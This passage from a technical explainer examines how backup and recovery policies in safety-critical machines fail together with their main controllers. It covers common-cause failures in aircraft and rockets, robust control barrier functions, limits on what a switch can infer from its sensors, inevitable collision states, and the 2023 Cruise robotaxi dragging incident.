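This limits what even a perfect backup can do. In the earlier example, the braking policy took over too close to the wall to stop the car. A recovery policy is therefore perfect if it never fails from a state in its recoverable set. The bound needs another term for handovers outside that set.

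One way to adapt the bound is to count whole drives. Let h be the chance that a drive includes a handover or needs one. Let s be the share of those drives on which the backup gets control too late or not at all. The chance of a crash is then at most:

C + h × (s + pB)

If h is 10⁻³ and both s and pB are 10⁻², the second part is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Making the backup perfect would only halve it, because late handovers would remain. The value of s also depends on the task policy, because a policy that suddenly gets into trouble leaves the switch less time than one that drifts slowly towards danger.

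Littlewood and Rushby analyse a design closer to this one, in which a simple monitor watches a complex aircraft system and raises an alarm if the system breaks a safety rule. Their bound on missed alarms includes a term for anything the monitor and the complex system share, such as sensors. But the bound covers only the monitor. They assume that some larger system responds to the alarm, whereas in a switching design the backup has to respond.

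Unnecessary handovers matter more in this setting too. A needless reactor shutdown costs money but leaves the reactor in a safe state, whereas a needless intervention in flight can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby cite American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. Its designers had set a monitor to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

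A single design failure in testing proves that a learned backup is imperfect. pB then becomes 1, and the bound pA × pB is just pA, no lower than it would be without the backup. The backup for the simulated robot Ant failed in 8.7% of handovers, so it is far from the kind of system the argument covers. For such a backup, engineers have to return to the covariance formula.

They don't necessarily have to estimate the covariance separately, because the same probability can be written another way:

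P(both fail) = P(task policy fails) × P(backup fails, given that the task policy fails)

If the switch hands over exactly when the task policy would otherwise fail, the last factor is the backup's probability of failure on demand. On the slippery floor, the product is 1% × 10% = 0.1%, as before. Testing a backup from real handover states therefore already accounts for the covariance, but only for the task policy that produced those states.

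### What the spare parts had in common

Several well-funded redundant systems have failed because a single cause disabled both the main unit and its backup. This has happened in different ways, the simplest being that both units had the same design. Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996 with two units that measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a running spare with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the spare shut down about 37 seconds into the flight, and the active unit shut down 72 milliseconds later.

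The software in both units converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a rocket that gained horizontal speed more slowly. On Ariane 5 the number was too big, and although the calculation had no use after lift-off, the specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

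An identical spare is a sensible defence against parts that break at random, but not against a design fault, because the same input makes both copies fail. The Inquiry Board found that the Ariane programme had concentrated on random failures.

Having a second team write the spare's software might not have been enough either. The specification left out the data on Ariane 5's trajectory, so both teams would have lacked it. Keeping teams apart can also restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against using different software versions on the 777 for this reason.

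In February 2005, fuel stopped moving to the tanks that feed the engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. The aircraft had spare equipment that could have helped, but the logic for using it was wrong. Two computers manage the fuel, with one in charge at a time. According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators, the fuel stopped moving because the computer in charge lost its outputs. That computer stayed in control, possibly because the other one was in even worse condition.

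A separate device could also warn of low fuel. But the flight warning computer was designed to ignore that warning unless both fuel computers had failed, and one still counted as working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. One engine stopped and a second began to fail before the pilots opened the valves that connect the fuel supplies. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

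The spare fuel computer and the separate warning both depended on correctly judging whether the first computer was healthy. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks. A wrong distribution would have shown up early in the flight, whatever the computers reported about their own health.

In the third case, several components shared the same data. In October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air data units began to send incorrect values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, says that false readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow led the flight control computers to pitch the aircraft down. The other two units were working correctly, but the faulty one didn't mark its data as invalid (Aviation Safety Network, *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA,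 Tuesday 7 October 2008*), and the computers' filter let some of the false readings through.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that the filtering software had no independent backup, even though the aircraft had three sensor units. A recovery policy that read the same filtered angle would have received the same false value. An error in perception can therefore make both policies fail, even if they share no code.

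### Policies that learn from the same source

A task policy and a learned backup can share much more than a sensor. Engineers may train both on the same recordings or in the same simulator. If the recordings contain no wet floors, neither policy has learned to handle one. If the simulator's floor has too much grip, both will brake too late on a real floor. The policies may also share an objective. If the labels for "violation" leave out some type of damage, neither policy is trained to avoid it.

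A shared encoder, the network that turns camera images into the numbers a policy uses, has much the same effect as the A330's filter. Suppose the encoder misses a glass door on one drive in 10,000, and both policies then crash. Suppose also that separate faults in the policies make them fail together on one drive in 100,000. Both then fail on 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of drives, and the encoder causes over 90% of those failures. Retraining the backup with the same encoder can prevent only the rest.

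Recovery RL's safety critic is a shared component of this kind because it guides both the switch and the recovery policy. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous action as safe, the switch may let the task policy take it, and the recovery policy may choose the same action if it takes over. SEVI's recovery policy also learns from its critic's ratings, but it learns from human demonstrations as well.

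Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, raise the same concern about language models, where developers often use a second model to check the first. They argue that the checker often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots, but they don't measure how often, and the paper describes their own alternative product.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured shared failures in programs, not control policies. They repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to a million more tests.

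Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. One very faulty program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected figure. So although the excess is smaller than the tenfold one in the original experiment, it doesn't show that the agents were more independent than the students.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 125.

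Using different agents did little to prevent programs from failing together. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Changing the programming language didn't remove the overlap either.

Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible influence on failures in common, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty or the shared specification. Knight and Leveson's students made the same geometric mistakes as each other even though they had no common training set of that kind.

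Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. However, 27 of the programs had never failed on their own, and any two of them outvote the third program in a group. Groups with at least two of these programs account for 10,296 of the 11,844, so most of the groups without failures succeeded because they contained good programs, not because their faulty programs differed.

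Engineers can look for the same overlap in control policies by running both policies from the same test states. If each policy fails from 100 of 10,000 states and the failures are independent, both should fail from the same state about once. Forty shared failures would suggest a common cause or a set of states that are hard for both policies. The engineers could then retrain the backup with a different encoder, simulator or data set, changing one at a time, and repeat the test. If a new encoder cut the shared failures from 40 to five without changing the backup's overall failure rate, the old encoder probably caused most of them.

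## What happens when the model or the sensors are wrong?

A wrong model can make both policies fail at once, as a shared encoder can. It also undermines the proof or plan check that gave engineers a reason to trust the backup.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, and the switch hands control to the braking policy 60 m from the wall. The model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 56.25 m and puts the handover state inside the recoverable set. But the road is wet, and the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s². The car needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(30² − 2 × 5 × 60) = √300, or about 17 m/s.

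A formal proof and a plan check would both have approved this handover, with 3.75 m to spare, because both use the 8 m/s² figure.

The car's speedometer shows the error after a tenth of a second of braking, when the car is doing 29.5 m/s instead of the predicted 29.2 m/s. But by then the car is 57 m from the wall and needs 87 m to stop.

### How errors grow along a plan

Small errors in a model can also add up to a large one. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong by at most e at each step. Suppose also that a difference between two states grows by at most a factor of L from one step to the next. After one step, the machine is at most e away from the predicted path. After two steps it is at most Le + e away, because the first error has grown and a new one has joined it. After N steps, the sum is:

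deviation ≤ e(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L = 1, the errors simply add up to Ne. The table uses e = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

These are upper bounds, and real errors often partly cancel. But a check meant to cover every case must require the whole predicted path to stay at least this far from the safety limits. With L = 1.1, a backup that reaches safety in 10 steps needs a margin of 0.16, while one that takes 50 steps needs 11.6, which may be more than the available space.

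Feedback helps by reducing L. In the corridor example, the backup pushes back harder the further the drone drifts. If a steady wind accelerates the drone at 0.2 m/s², a drone that starts at rest on the centreline drifts 0.2 m and stays there, because at that distance the backup pushes as hard as the wind. A fixed list of commands based on a windless model would let the drone drift 1 m in just over three seconds.

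Feedback works only while the motors or brakes have spare capacity. On the wet road, the car is already braking as hard as its tyres allow, so measuring the error doesn't help it stop.

### Allowing for the worst disturbance

The most direct defence is to assume a limit on the model's error and plan for the worst case within that limit. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) does this for a common type of safety filter.

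A control barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter changes the task policy's command as little as possible while limiting how fast h can fall as it approaches zero. For machines with limited motors, finding an h for which a permitted command always exists is often hard. A backup control barrier function avoids this problem by applying h to the path the machine would follow if the backup took over now. As in model predictive shielding, that path must be safe and end in a region where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely.

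The disturbance-robust version requires h to stay above a margin along that path, instead of just above zero. The margin accounts for the furthest a bounded disturbance could push the machine off the predicted path. For a simple moving object with a disturbance limit of 0.08, the general formula bounds the deviation at 0.20 after 1.25 seconds, but at 11.8 after 5 seconds. A longer recovery therefore lets the filter permit more states at first, because the object has more time to reach safety, but eventually the growing margin rules out more states than the extra time adds.

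The researchers also simulated a spacecraft that had to keep its rotation below 1 radian per second. Its backup slows the rotation in proportion to its speed, and this feedback stops the deviation from growing indefinitely. The standard filter, which ignores disturbances, let the spacecraft exceed the limit several times, but the robust filter never did.

That result follows from the theorem, since the simulated disturbance stayed within the assumed limit. The backup must also be able to hold the machine in its final region under every disturbance within that limit. For the car, allowing for wet roads means assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² everywhere, so the switch acts at 90 m even on a dry road, nearly 34 m sooner than necessary. If the road is icy and the tyres deliver only 1 m/s², the car needs 450 m to stop and the guarantee still fails.

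### Estimating the error while the machine runs

A machine can be less cautious if it measures how wrong its model is. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, compare the machine's actual motion with the model's prediction and treat the difference as an estimate of the disturbance. The error in this estimate is at most:

De^(−λt) + (R/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

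Here D is the largest possible disturbance, R is the fastest rate at which it can change, and λ is how quickly the estimator reacts. In one of their simulations, D was 0.08 and R was 0.016. If λ were 2, the limit on the error would fall from 0.08 to about 0.008 within a few seconds.

The estimate describes the present disturbance, but the check depends on the disturbance during a future recovery. The filter therefore holds the estimate constant along the predicted path and allows for further change at the rate R. With these numbers, the allowance for a moment 4.5 seconds ahead is 0.008 + 0.016 × 4.5 = 0.08, which is no better than having no estimate. The method helps for shorter recoveries. In the simulation, it kept the object safe while letting it move faster than the worst-case method did.

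The assumed limit on R is a weak point for a car. Grip might drop from 8 to 5 m/s² over one metre of road, which the car crosses in a thirtieth of a second. Allowing for such sudden changes makes the estimate almost useless.

Other errors stay constant, such as a wrong figure for a machine's weight. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone about 59% heavier than the weight in its model. A standard filter that used the model's weight intervened too late, and the drone dropped below its minimum height. Their own filter estimates six unknown quantities, including weight and air resistance, and keeps a bound on the possible error in each. With this filter, the drone stayed within its safety limits.

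This method assumes that the unknown quantities are constant, that each lies in a known range, and that the engineers know how each one enters the equations. The backup also has to work for every value in those ranges. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds even if the machine's movements provide little information about the unknown quantities, but the error limits then stop shrinking and the filter remains cautious. This would happen with a car at a steady speed, because cruising provides little information about how hard the tyres can brake.

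With either method, the margins can rule out every command. The backup then has to take over completely, so these filters still depend on a backup that works under all the errors the engineers allowed for.

### Learning the model, with confidence sets

Sometimes engineers don't have good equations to start from. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, learn how the machine moves from data. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and the variance is larger where the model has seen less data. Their system uses it to decide whether the task policy may act:

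1. It starts from the measured state and a small region around it that allows for sensor noise.
2. It predicts the result of the task policy's action, followed by a fixed number of steps under the backup.
3. At each step, it draws an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a very high probability, such as 99.999%.
4. It allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a region that the backup never leaves. Otherwise, the backup acts.

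As in RECREG, the risks tolerated at each step add up to a limit for the whole run. For a simulated hopping robot, the tolerance was 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps, which guarantees at least a 90% chance of no violation. A further theorem connects the ellipsoids to the real machine, assuming that the machine's behaviour and the backup change smoothly with the state, that the model's uncertainty estimate is large enough to cover its errors, and that the true distribution of states is close to Gaussian. Engineers must also supply the backup and its safe region in advance, which requires some knowledge of the machine.

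Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. By the end of training, it had no violations on any task. Constrained policy optimization, which has no backup, had violations on eight. Model predictive shielding was equally safe, but the researchers gave it the exact model and removed the disturbances and sensor noise.

The method violated the safety limits early in training, when the model's uncertainty estimates were not yet accurate. Confidence ellipsoids that are too small can fit inside the safety limits when the true state does not, so the system lets the task policy continue into states from which the backup can't recover.

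We can learn little about the confidence sets from the hopping robot, because the backup was in control at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends on a good backup with a large enough safe region.

They also tested whether the predicted states were close to Gaussian, using 5,000 samples at each step. The results were mostly good for the pole on a cart. On one obstacle course, the samples failed at 13 of 21 steps, including the last nine. With so many samples, a test can fail because of a small and harmless departure from a Gaussian shape. But the guarantee depends on events with a chance of one in 100,000, and 5,000 samples are unlikely to include even one. The samples also came from the learned model, so the test can't show whether that model matches a real machine.

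The ellipsoids are also smaller than the theorem requires, because the paper sets their size with a formula for a single variable. For a machine with four state variables and a tolerance of one in 100,000, such an ellipsoid contains about 99.89% of a Gaussian distribution, not 99.999%. The extra risk is smaller than this suggests, because the chance of crossing any one flat safety limit at any one step is still at most one in 100,000. But a recovery has many steps and usually several limits, and the theorem doesn't add up these chances.

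A learned model's predictions can also be wrong on the wet road even when their variance is low. If the model's inputs are only distance, speed and the braking command, and all its data come from dry roads, the inputs don't distinguish a wet road from a dry one. The variance therefore rises for unusual speeds but not for a wet surface.

### When the machine doesn't know its own state

Most of these methods also assume exact measurements of the machine's state. Suppose the car's speed reading could be wrong by 0.5 m/s and its distance reading by 2 m. If the instruments show 30 m/s, the true speed could be 30.5 m/s, and the car would need 58.1 m to stop. The switch must then act at a measured distance of 60.1 m instead of 56.25 m.

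Sensor errors affect the whole of a long recovery, not just its starting point, because the backup keeps reacting to the wrong readings. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) handles this with an envelope around the estimated path, wide enough to contain the true one. The machine is safe if the whole envelope is safe. The method assumes limited sensor noise, a known limit on the estimator's error, and a correct model of how the machine moves.

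The disturbance estimator from 2025 assumes the state is exact and treats any mismatch as model error, while the 2026 method assumes the model is exact and allows for errors in the state. Engineers can't simply combine the two guarantees for a machine that has both kinds of error. If the drone seems to drift, the cause might be the wind or a faulty position reading, and each requires a different response.

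### A guard needs a model of the world

An envelope can cover an error of 2 m, but not a lorry that the cameras miss altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that this is the main difficulty in assuring self-driving cars. A car chooses its actions using a model of the road layout, other vehicles and pedestrians. Engineers can add a guard that simulates each proposed action in the model and blocks the unsafe ones. They can build the guard with traditional methods and verify it thoroughly. But the model is built by a perception system based on machine learning, and if the lorry is missing from the model, the guard won't block an action that would hit it.

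Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can give strong assurance for such a perception system, because its workings are too opaque to analyse and tests can cover only a fraction of the scenes it will meet. They acknowledge the rival view that training, analysis and testing can provide some assurance, and they see value in combining the two. Their paper is an argument with no experiments, so it doesn't show how often perception errors defeat a guard. The argument still applies to most of the designs in earlier sections, because they need some description of the machine's surroundings.

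They suggest basing the guard on a much simpler model that doesn't need machine learning. Automatic emergency braking, for example, can use radar and a basic model of how the vehicle moves, and engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it may brake harshly or when there is no danger, it does nothing about other hazards, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

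An intermediate safety system could make such interventions rarer. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system, with a different and simpler model, might treat the object as a possible hazard much earlier and have the car change lanes. Engineers wouldn't have to prove that this intermediate system is safe, because it is only meant to reduce how often the emergency brakes are needed.

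In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby want to make the main model trustworthy. They propose a perception system that uses its current model to predict what the sensors will detect next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error would trigger a slower, more careful process. These errors could reveal a lorry that suddenly appears, but not necessarily a wet road before the car brakes. Radar doesn't measure grip either, so even the simple emergency brake depends on an assumption about the tyres' grip.

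### When two situations look the same

Better software can't always solve a sensing problem, because the sensors may not provide enough information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every possible switch. (The paper also examines when a safety guarantee can survive a change of task policy.)

Suppose the car is 92 m from the wall at 30 m/s, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 89 m away. On a dry road this is perfectly safe, but on a wet road it needs 90 m to stop, so the backup would fail. The switch has to decide from its sensors which road it is on. Three numbers describe how well it can do:

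- The risk α is the chance that, on a wet road, the switch allows an unsafe action.
- The lost usefulness β is the chance that, on a dry road, it blocks the safe action of holding speed.
- The distinguishability δ is the largest difference between the two roads in the probability of any possible sensor result. It is 0 if the roads look identical and 1 if the switch can always tell them apart.

The theorem says that these numbers always satisfy:

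α + β + δ ≥ 1

The switch's decision depends only on its sensor data and perhaps some randomness of its own, so the chance that it allows the action can differ between the two roads by at most δ. On a wet road that chance is at most α, so on a dry road it is at most α + δ. The chance on a dry road is also 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, and rearranging gives the result.

If δ is 0.3 and the engineers accept a risk of 0.01, the switch can let the car hold its speed on a dry road at most 31% of the time, so it intervenes needlessly at least 69% of the time. For the switch to allow the action 90% of the time at the same risk, δ would have to be at least 0.89.

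More observations can raise δ, but often slowly. For sensors with Gaussian noise whose average readings depend linearly on the state, Wan and colleagues show that δ can grow no faster than the square root of the number of observations. If the average reading differs between the two roads by only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, δ is at most 0.05√T after T readings, so reaching 0.89 takes at least 317 readings. At ten readings a second, that takes more than half a minute, during which the car would travel over 900 m. If the two roads produce exactly the same readings, taking more of them doesn't help. A test that makes the readings differ, such as a brief hard brake, could help much more than waiting.

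Control theorists already knew that a controller can't respond differently to situations it can't tell apart. Wan and colleagues show that there is also a penalty when it can only partly tell situations apart, and their result holds for any kind of sensor. A machine with imperfect sensors can still be safe, and they describe three ways to keep it safe that don't require telling the situations apart.

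Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance. A vehicle that works only inside a warehouse doesn't need to recognise wet roads if the engineers can show that the warehouse floor stays dry.

The switch can also allow only actions that are safe in every situation it hasn't ruled out. For the car, this means planning for 5 m/s² whenever the road might be wet. This works only if the switch rules out situations reliably, which is easy to get wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that if a machine has 13 state variables, each with its own 95% confidence interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right only about 51% of the time.

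If no proposed action is safe in all the remaining situations, the switch can hand control to a certified backup. But the backup must also work in all of them, and whether it does depends on when it gets control. Full braking at 92 m stops the car in time on either road, but at 80 m it does so only if the road is dry.

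## What if the system reaches a state with no recovery?

At 80 m from the wall on a wet road, the car can no longer stop in time. A policy that steers as well as brakes could still avoid the crash if the next lane is empty, but no policy could if there are walls on both sides.

The braking policy fails in both situations, but replacing it with a better backup would help only where steering would have worked, because that state is viable. In the other situation, even a perfect backup would have hit the wall, so the problem is whatever brought the car there, such as a switch that acted too late.

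A recovery policy can also cause harm by working as designed in a situation its designers didn't foresee. Testing whether it works as designed won't reveal this kind of failure.

### States from which every policy fails

*Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions* (Aubin, 1988) gives an early mathematical account of the viability kernel, the set of all viable states. Aubin describes a machine by listing, for every state, all the ways the state could change next. A set of states is a "viability domain" if, from each state in it, at least one possible path stays in the set forever. Under some continuity conditions, any closed set of permitted states contains a largest viability domain, which is the kernel. The kernel can be empty, which means every path eventually breaks a limit.

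The 2004 robotics paper *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits something, whatever it does. If collisions are the only violations, these are the states outside the viability kernel. The car travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road, with no room to swerve, is in such a state whenever it is less than 45 m from the wall.

A collision can become inevitable long before it happens. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane can't get out, every state inside the cave leads to a collision, however far the plane is from the rock. So does every state outside the cave from which the plane can't avoid flying in.

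Engineers can show that a state is viable by finding one plan that works, but to show that a collision is inevitable they have to rule out every plan. The standard method divides the range of each state variable into steps and checks every combination. With 100 steps per variable, a machine with four variables has 100 million combinations. A drone with 12 variables has 10²⁴, and storing one byte for each would fill a trillion one-terabyte disks.

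Two obstacles together can also leave a car no gap, even if it could swerve around either one alone. Althoff, Brand and colleagues (2011) explain in *Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles* that a robot therefore can't treat each obstacle separately, and normally has to restart the whole calculation when a new object appears. They propose a modified calculation that avoids restarting.

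In practice, a machine can rarely determine whether its state is viable. If it simulates its backup and the simulation ends in a crash, this shows only that this particular backup fails.

### How one event can end a guarantee

The safety guarantee for a switching design is usually a proof by induction that if the system starts in the recoverable set, every step the switch allows keeps it there. The proof covers only events that the model includes.

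Suppose the car is 100 m from the wall at 30 m/s on a dry road, well inside the recoverable set, when a tree falls across the road 40 m ahead. Even the best possible braking needs 45 m, so the car's state is no longer recoverable or even viable. Neither policy nor the switch made a mistake. The car's speed and position have hardly changed, but the tree has shrunk the recoverable set.

A failed actuator has the same effect. If a fault halves the braking when the car is 80 m from the wall, the car needs 112.5 m to stop. Other people can also break the induction, for example by driving across the centre line when the model assumes they stay in their lane.

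After such an event, the car will crash whatever the backup does, but a better backup can still make the crash less severe. Under its own backup, the car would hit the tree at about 16 m/s. With the best possible braking, it would hit at 10 m/s, with less than 40% of the energy. A proof that covers only whether a violation occurs does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

Engineers can make the induction hold in more situations by including more events in the model. *Inevitable collision states* applies this idea to robots with limited sensors, which have to plan for obstacles they can't see yet. If the car can see only 40 m ahead, it must stay below √(2 × 8 × 40), or about 25 m/s, to be able to stop for a stationary object just out of sight. This limit still doesn't guarantee that the car can stop for a tree that falls 10 m ahead. A car that had to be ready for every possible event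 could hardly drive at all. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* acknowledges that a robot's safety can't in general be ensured forever, although its method does ensure it in two special cases.

### Trying several fallbacks at once

If the state is still viable, the machine may only need a different fallback. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, give it a whole library to choose from, such as braking, changing lanes to the left and changing lanes to the right. Their method, PL-CBF, is a safety filter based on control barrier functions. At each step:

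1. It simulates every policy in the library for a few seconds, in parallel, and records the smallest safety margin along each path.
2. It keeps the policies whose margin stays positive and that leave at least one permitted command.
3. From these, it selects the policy that leaves the widest range of permitted commands.
4. It sends the permitted command closest to the one the task policy proposed.

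If no policy qualifies, it uses the one with the largest margin, even if that margin is negative, and offers no guarantee.

A library can contain only a few of the paths a machine could follow, so Kim and colleagues work out when it is sure to contain a safe one. Suppose some policy, not necessarily in the library, would keep a margin of at least γ. Let δ be the furthest that any possible path can be from the nearest path in the library, and let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. The library contains a safe path if:

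δ < γ/L

The library path nearest to the safe one differs from it by at most δ, so it loses at most Lδ of the margin, and Lδ is less than γ.

If the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, L is 1. Suppose a drone can only fly in a straight line at 1 m/s for four seconds. If the library has four headings, 90° apart, the safe heading could be up to 45° from the nearest of them, and the two paths could end 3.1 m apart. With 64 headings, they would end at most 0.2 m apart. The small library is sure to contain a safe path only if some path clears every obstacle by more than 3.1 m, while the large one needs a clearance of only 0.2 m. A real drone can also turn and change speed, which makes δ larger. PL-CBF never calculates δ when it runs, so the condition helps explain why larger libraries work better but doesn't let the machine detect when its own library is too small.

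### What the library could and couldn't rescue

Kim and colleagues tested how well the method works when the induction no longer holds. They checked that the backup policies were valid for the starting conditions, then changed the conditions during the run. The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs failed in each test. The two methods with several fallbacks choose from the same library in different ways.

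| Test | Best method with one fallback | Several fallbacks, choosing the smallest change to the command | PL-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a hospital corridor | 86 | 99 | 14 |
| Car on sudden black ice | 14 | 34 | 0 |
| Drone in a warehouse | 68 | 82 | 0 |
| Drone with a more realistic flight model | 1 | 16 | 0 |

In the driving test, a car travelling at 10 m/s met one or two obstacles on a patch of ice with a quarter of the normal grip. Braking was a valid backup on the dry road, but the methods that relied on it failed in 62% to 78% of runs. Changing lanes often still worked, so many of the states where braking failed were still viable.

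In the hospital test, stretchers came down a narrow corridor at 3 m/s and left no space to pass. The robot's top speed was 2.85 m/s, so it couldn't outrun them. During the run, PL-CBF could create new fallbacks that took the robot into a nearby room to wait until the stretchers had passed. The method that made the smallest change to the task policy's command had these fallbacks too, yet it succeeded only once. Kim and colleagues think this method kept the robot on its route until it was too late to reach a room.

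The comparison with single-fallback methods is less fair here, because they could only retreat along the corridor, which didn't help against faster stretchers. In the test with the more realistic drone, one of these methods failed only once in 100 runs. The results are good evidence that a machine needs a fallback that suits the situation, but it doesn't always need many.

PL-CBF failed in 14 hospital runs. Two ran out of time, and the other 12 had a collision or reached a point where no command was permitted. Some of those 12 may have reached states that no policy could have recovered from, and others may have failed because the library lacked the right policy. The cause is clearer in the warehouse, where PL-CBF failed in eight runs with four headings in its library and in none with 64, so the smaller library was probably missing policies that would have worked. Even so, zero failures in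 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Staying safe for a few simulated seconds also doesn't guarantee safety afterwards. A plane could pass a four-second check while flying into LaValle's cave. For a lasting guarantee, Kim and colleagues require every policy in the library to end in a region where it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. They also require the machine's behaviour and the safety limits to stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover the sudden ice or the approaching stretchers.

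### Learning which actions can be undone

A robot can also learn to estimate whether it can get back from a state. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return the robot to its starting state. They also trained a value function for the reset policy. If the value of the next action was too low, the robot stopped the attempt and switched to the reset policy.

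This value describes what one reset policy can do, so a low value may mean that no policy could bring the robot back, or just that this one hasn't learned how. In theory, a RECREG backup removes this ambiguity, but not until it is fully trained. It then fails to meet the safety limit only where every policy would.

A state can be safe even if the robot can't return from it. LaValle describes a car that can't reverse out of a dead-end alley but can avoid a collision by stopping. A robot that avoided every irreversible action would also avoid many safe states like this one.

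### A recovery that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing a junction in San Francisco next to a human-driven car. On the far side, a pedestrian had crossed the taxi's lane but had stopped in the other car's lane because of oncoming traffic. That car hit her and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped.

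The taxi then began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which took Cruise's driverless taxis off the state's roads, says the taxi travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before its final stop. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the taxi's software responded to a collision by either keeping the taxi still or pulling it out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, which part of the taxi was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so it directed the taxi to pull over.

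*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs how this happened from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably about two seconds before it hit her. Its body then largely hid her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A camera on its left side showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's. The taxi's estimate of its own location was also wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

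The taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman reports that it could have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the trapped pedestrian caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle.

Staying still would have been safer because it didn't depend on classifying the collision correctly. If the impact had really come from the side, a stationary taxi would have blocked a lane for a while, but any movement with a person underneath could injure her further. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little to gain by moving. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. If it had stayed still, they could have looked at the camera images before allowing it to move. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the taxi to clear the road quickly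 because people had previously criticised its vehicles for blocking traffic.

One of the two reports found no hardware or software failure. The recovery manoeuvre worked as designed but was wrong for the situation. A proof that the taxi always pulls over correctly after a side impact would not have prevented the injury. Koopman warns that the reports probably give the version most favourable to Cruise, and parts of the technical one are redacted. But Cruise's own recall confirms the main point, because its remedy was a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was.

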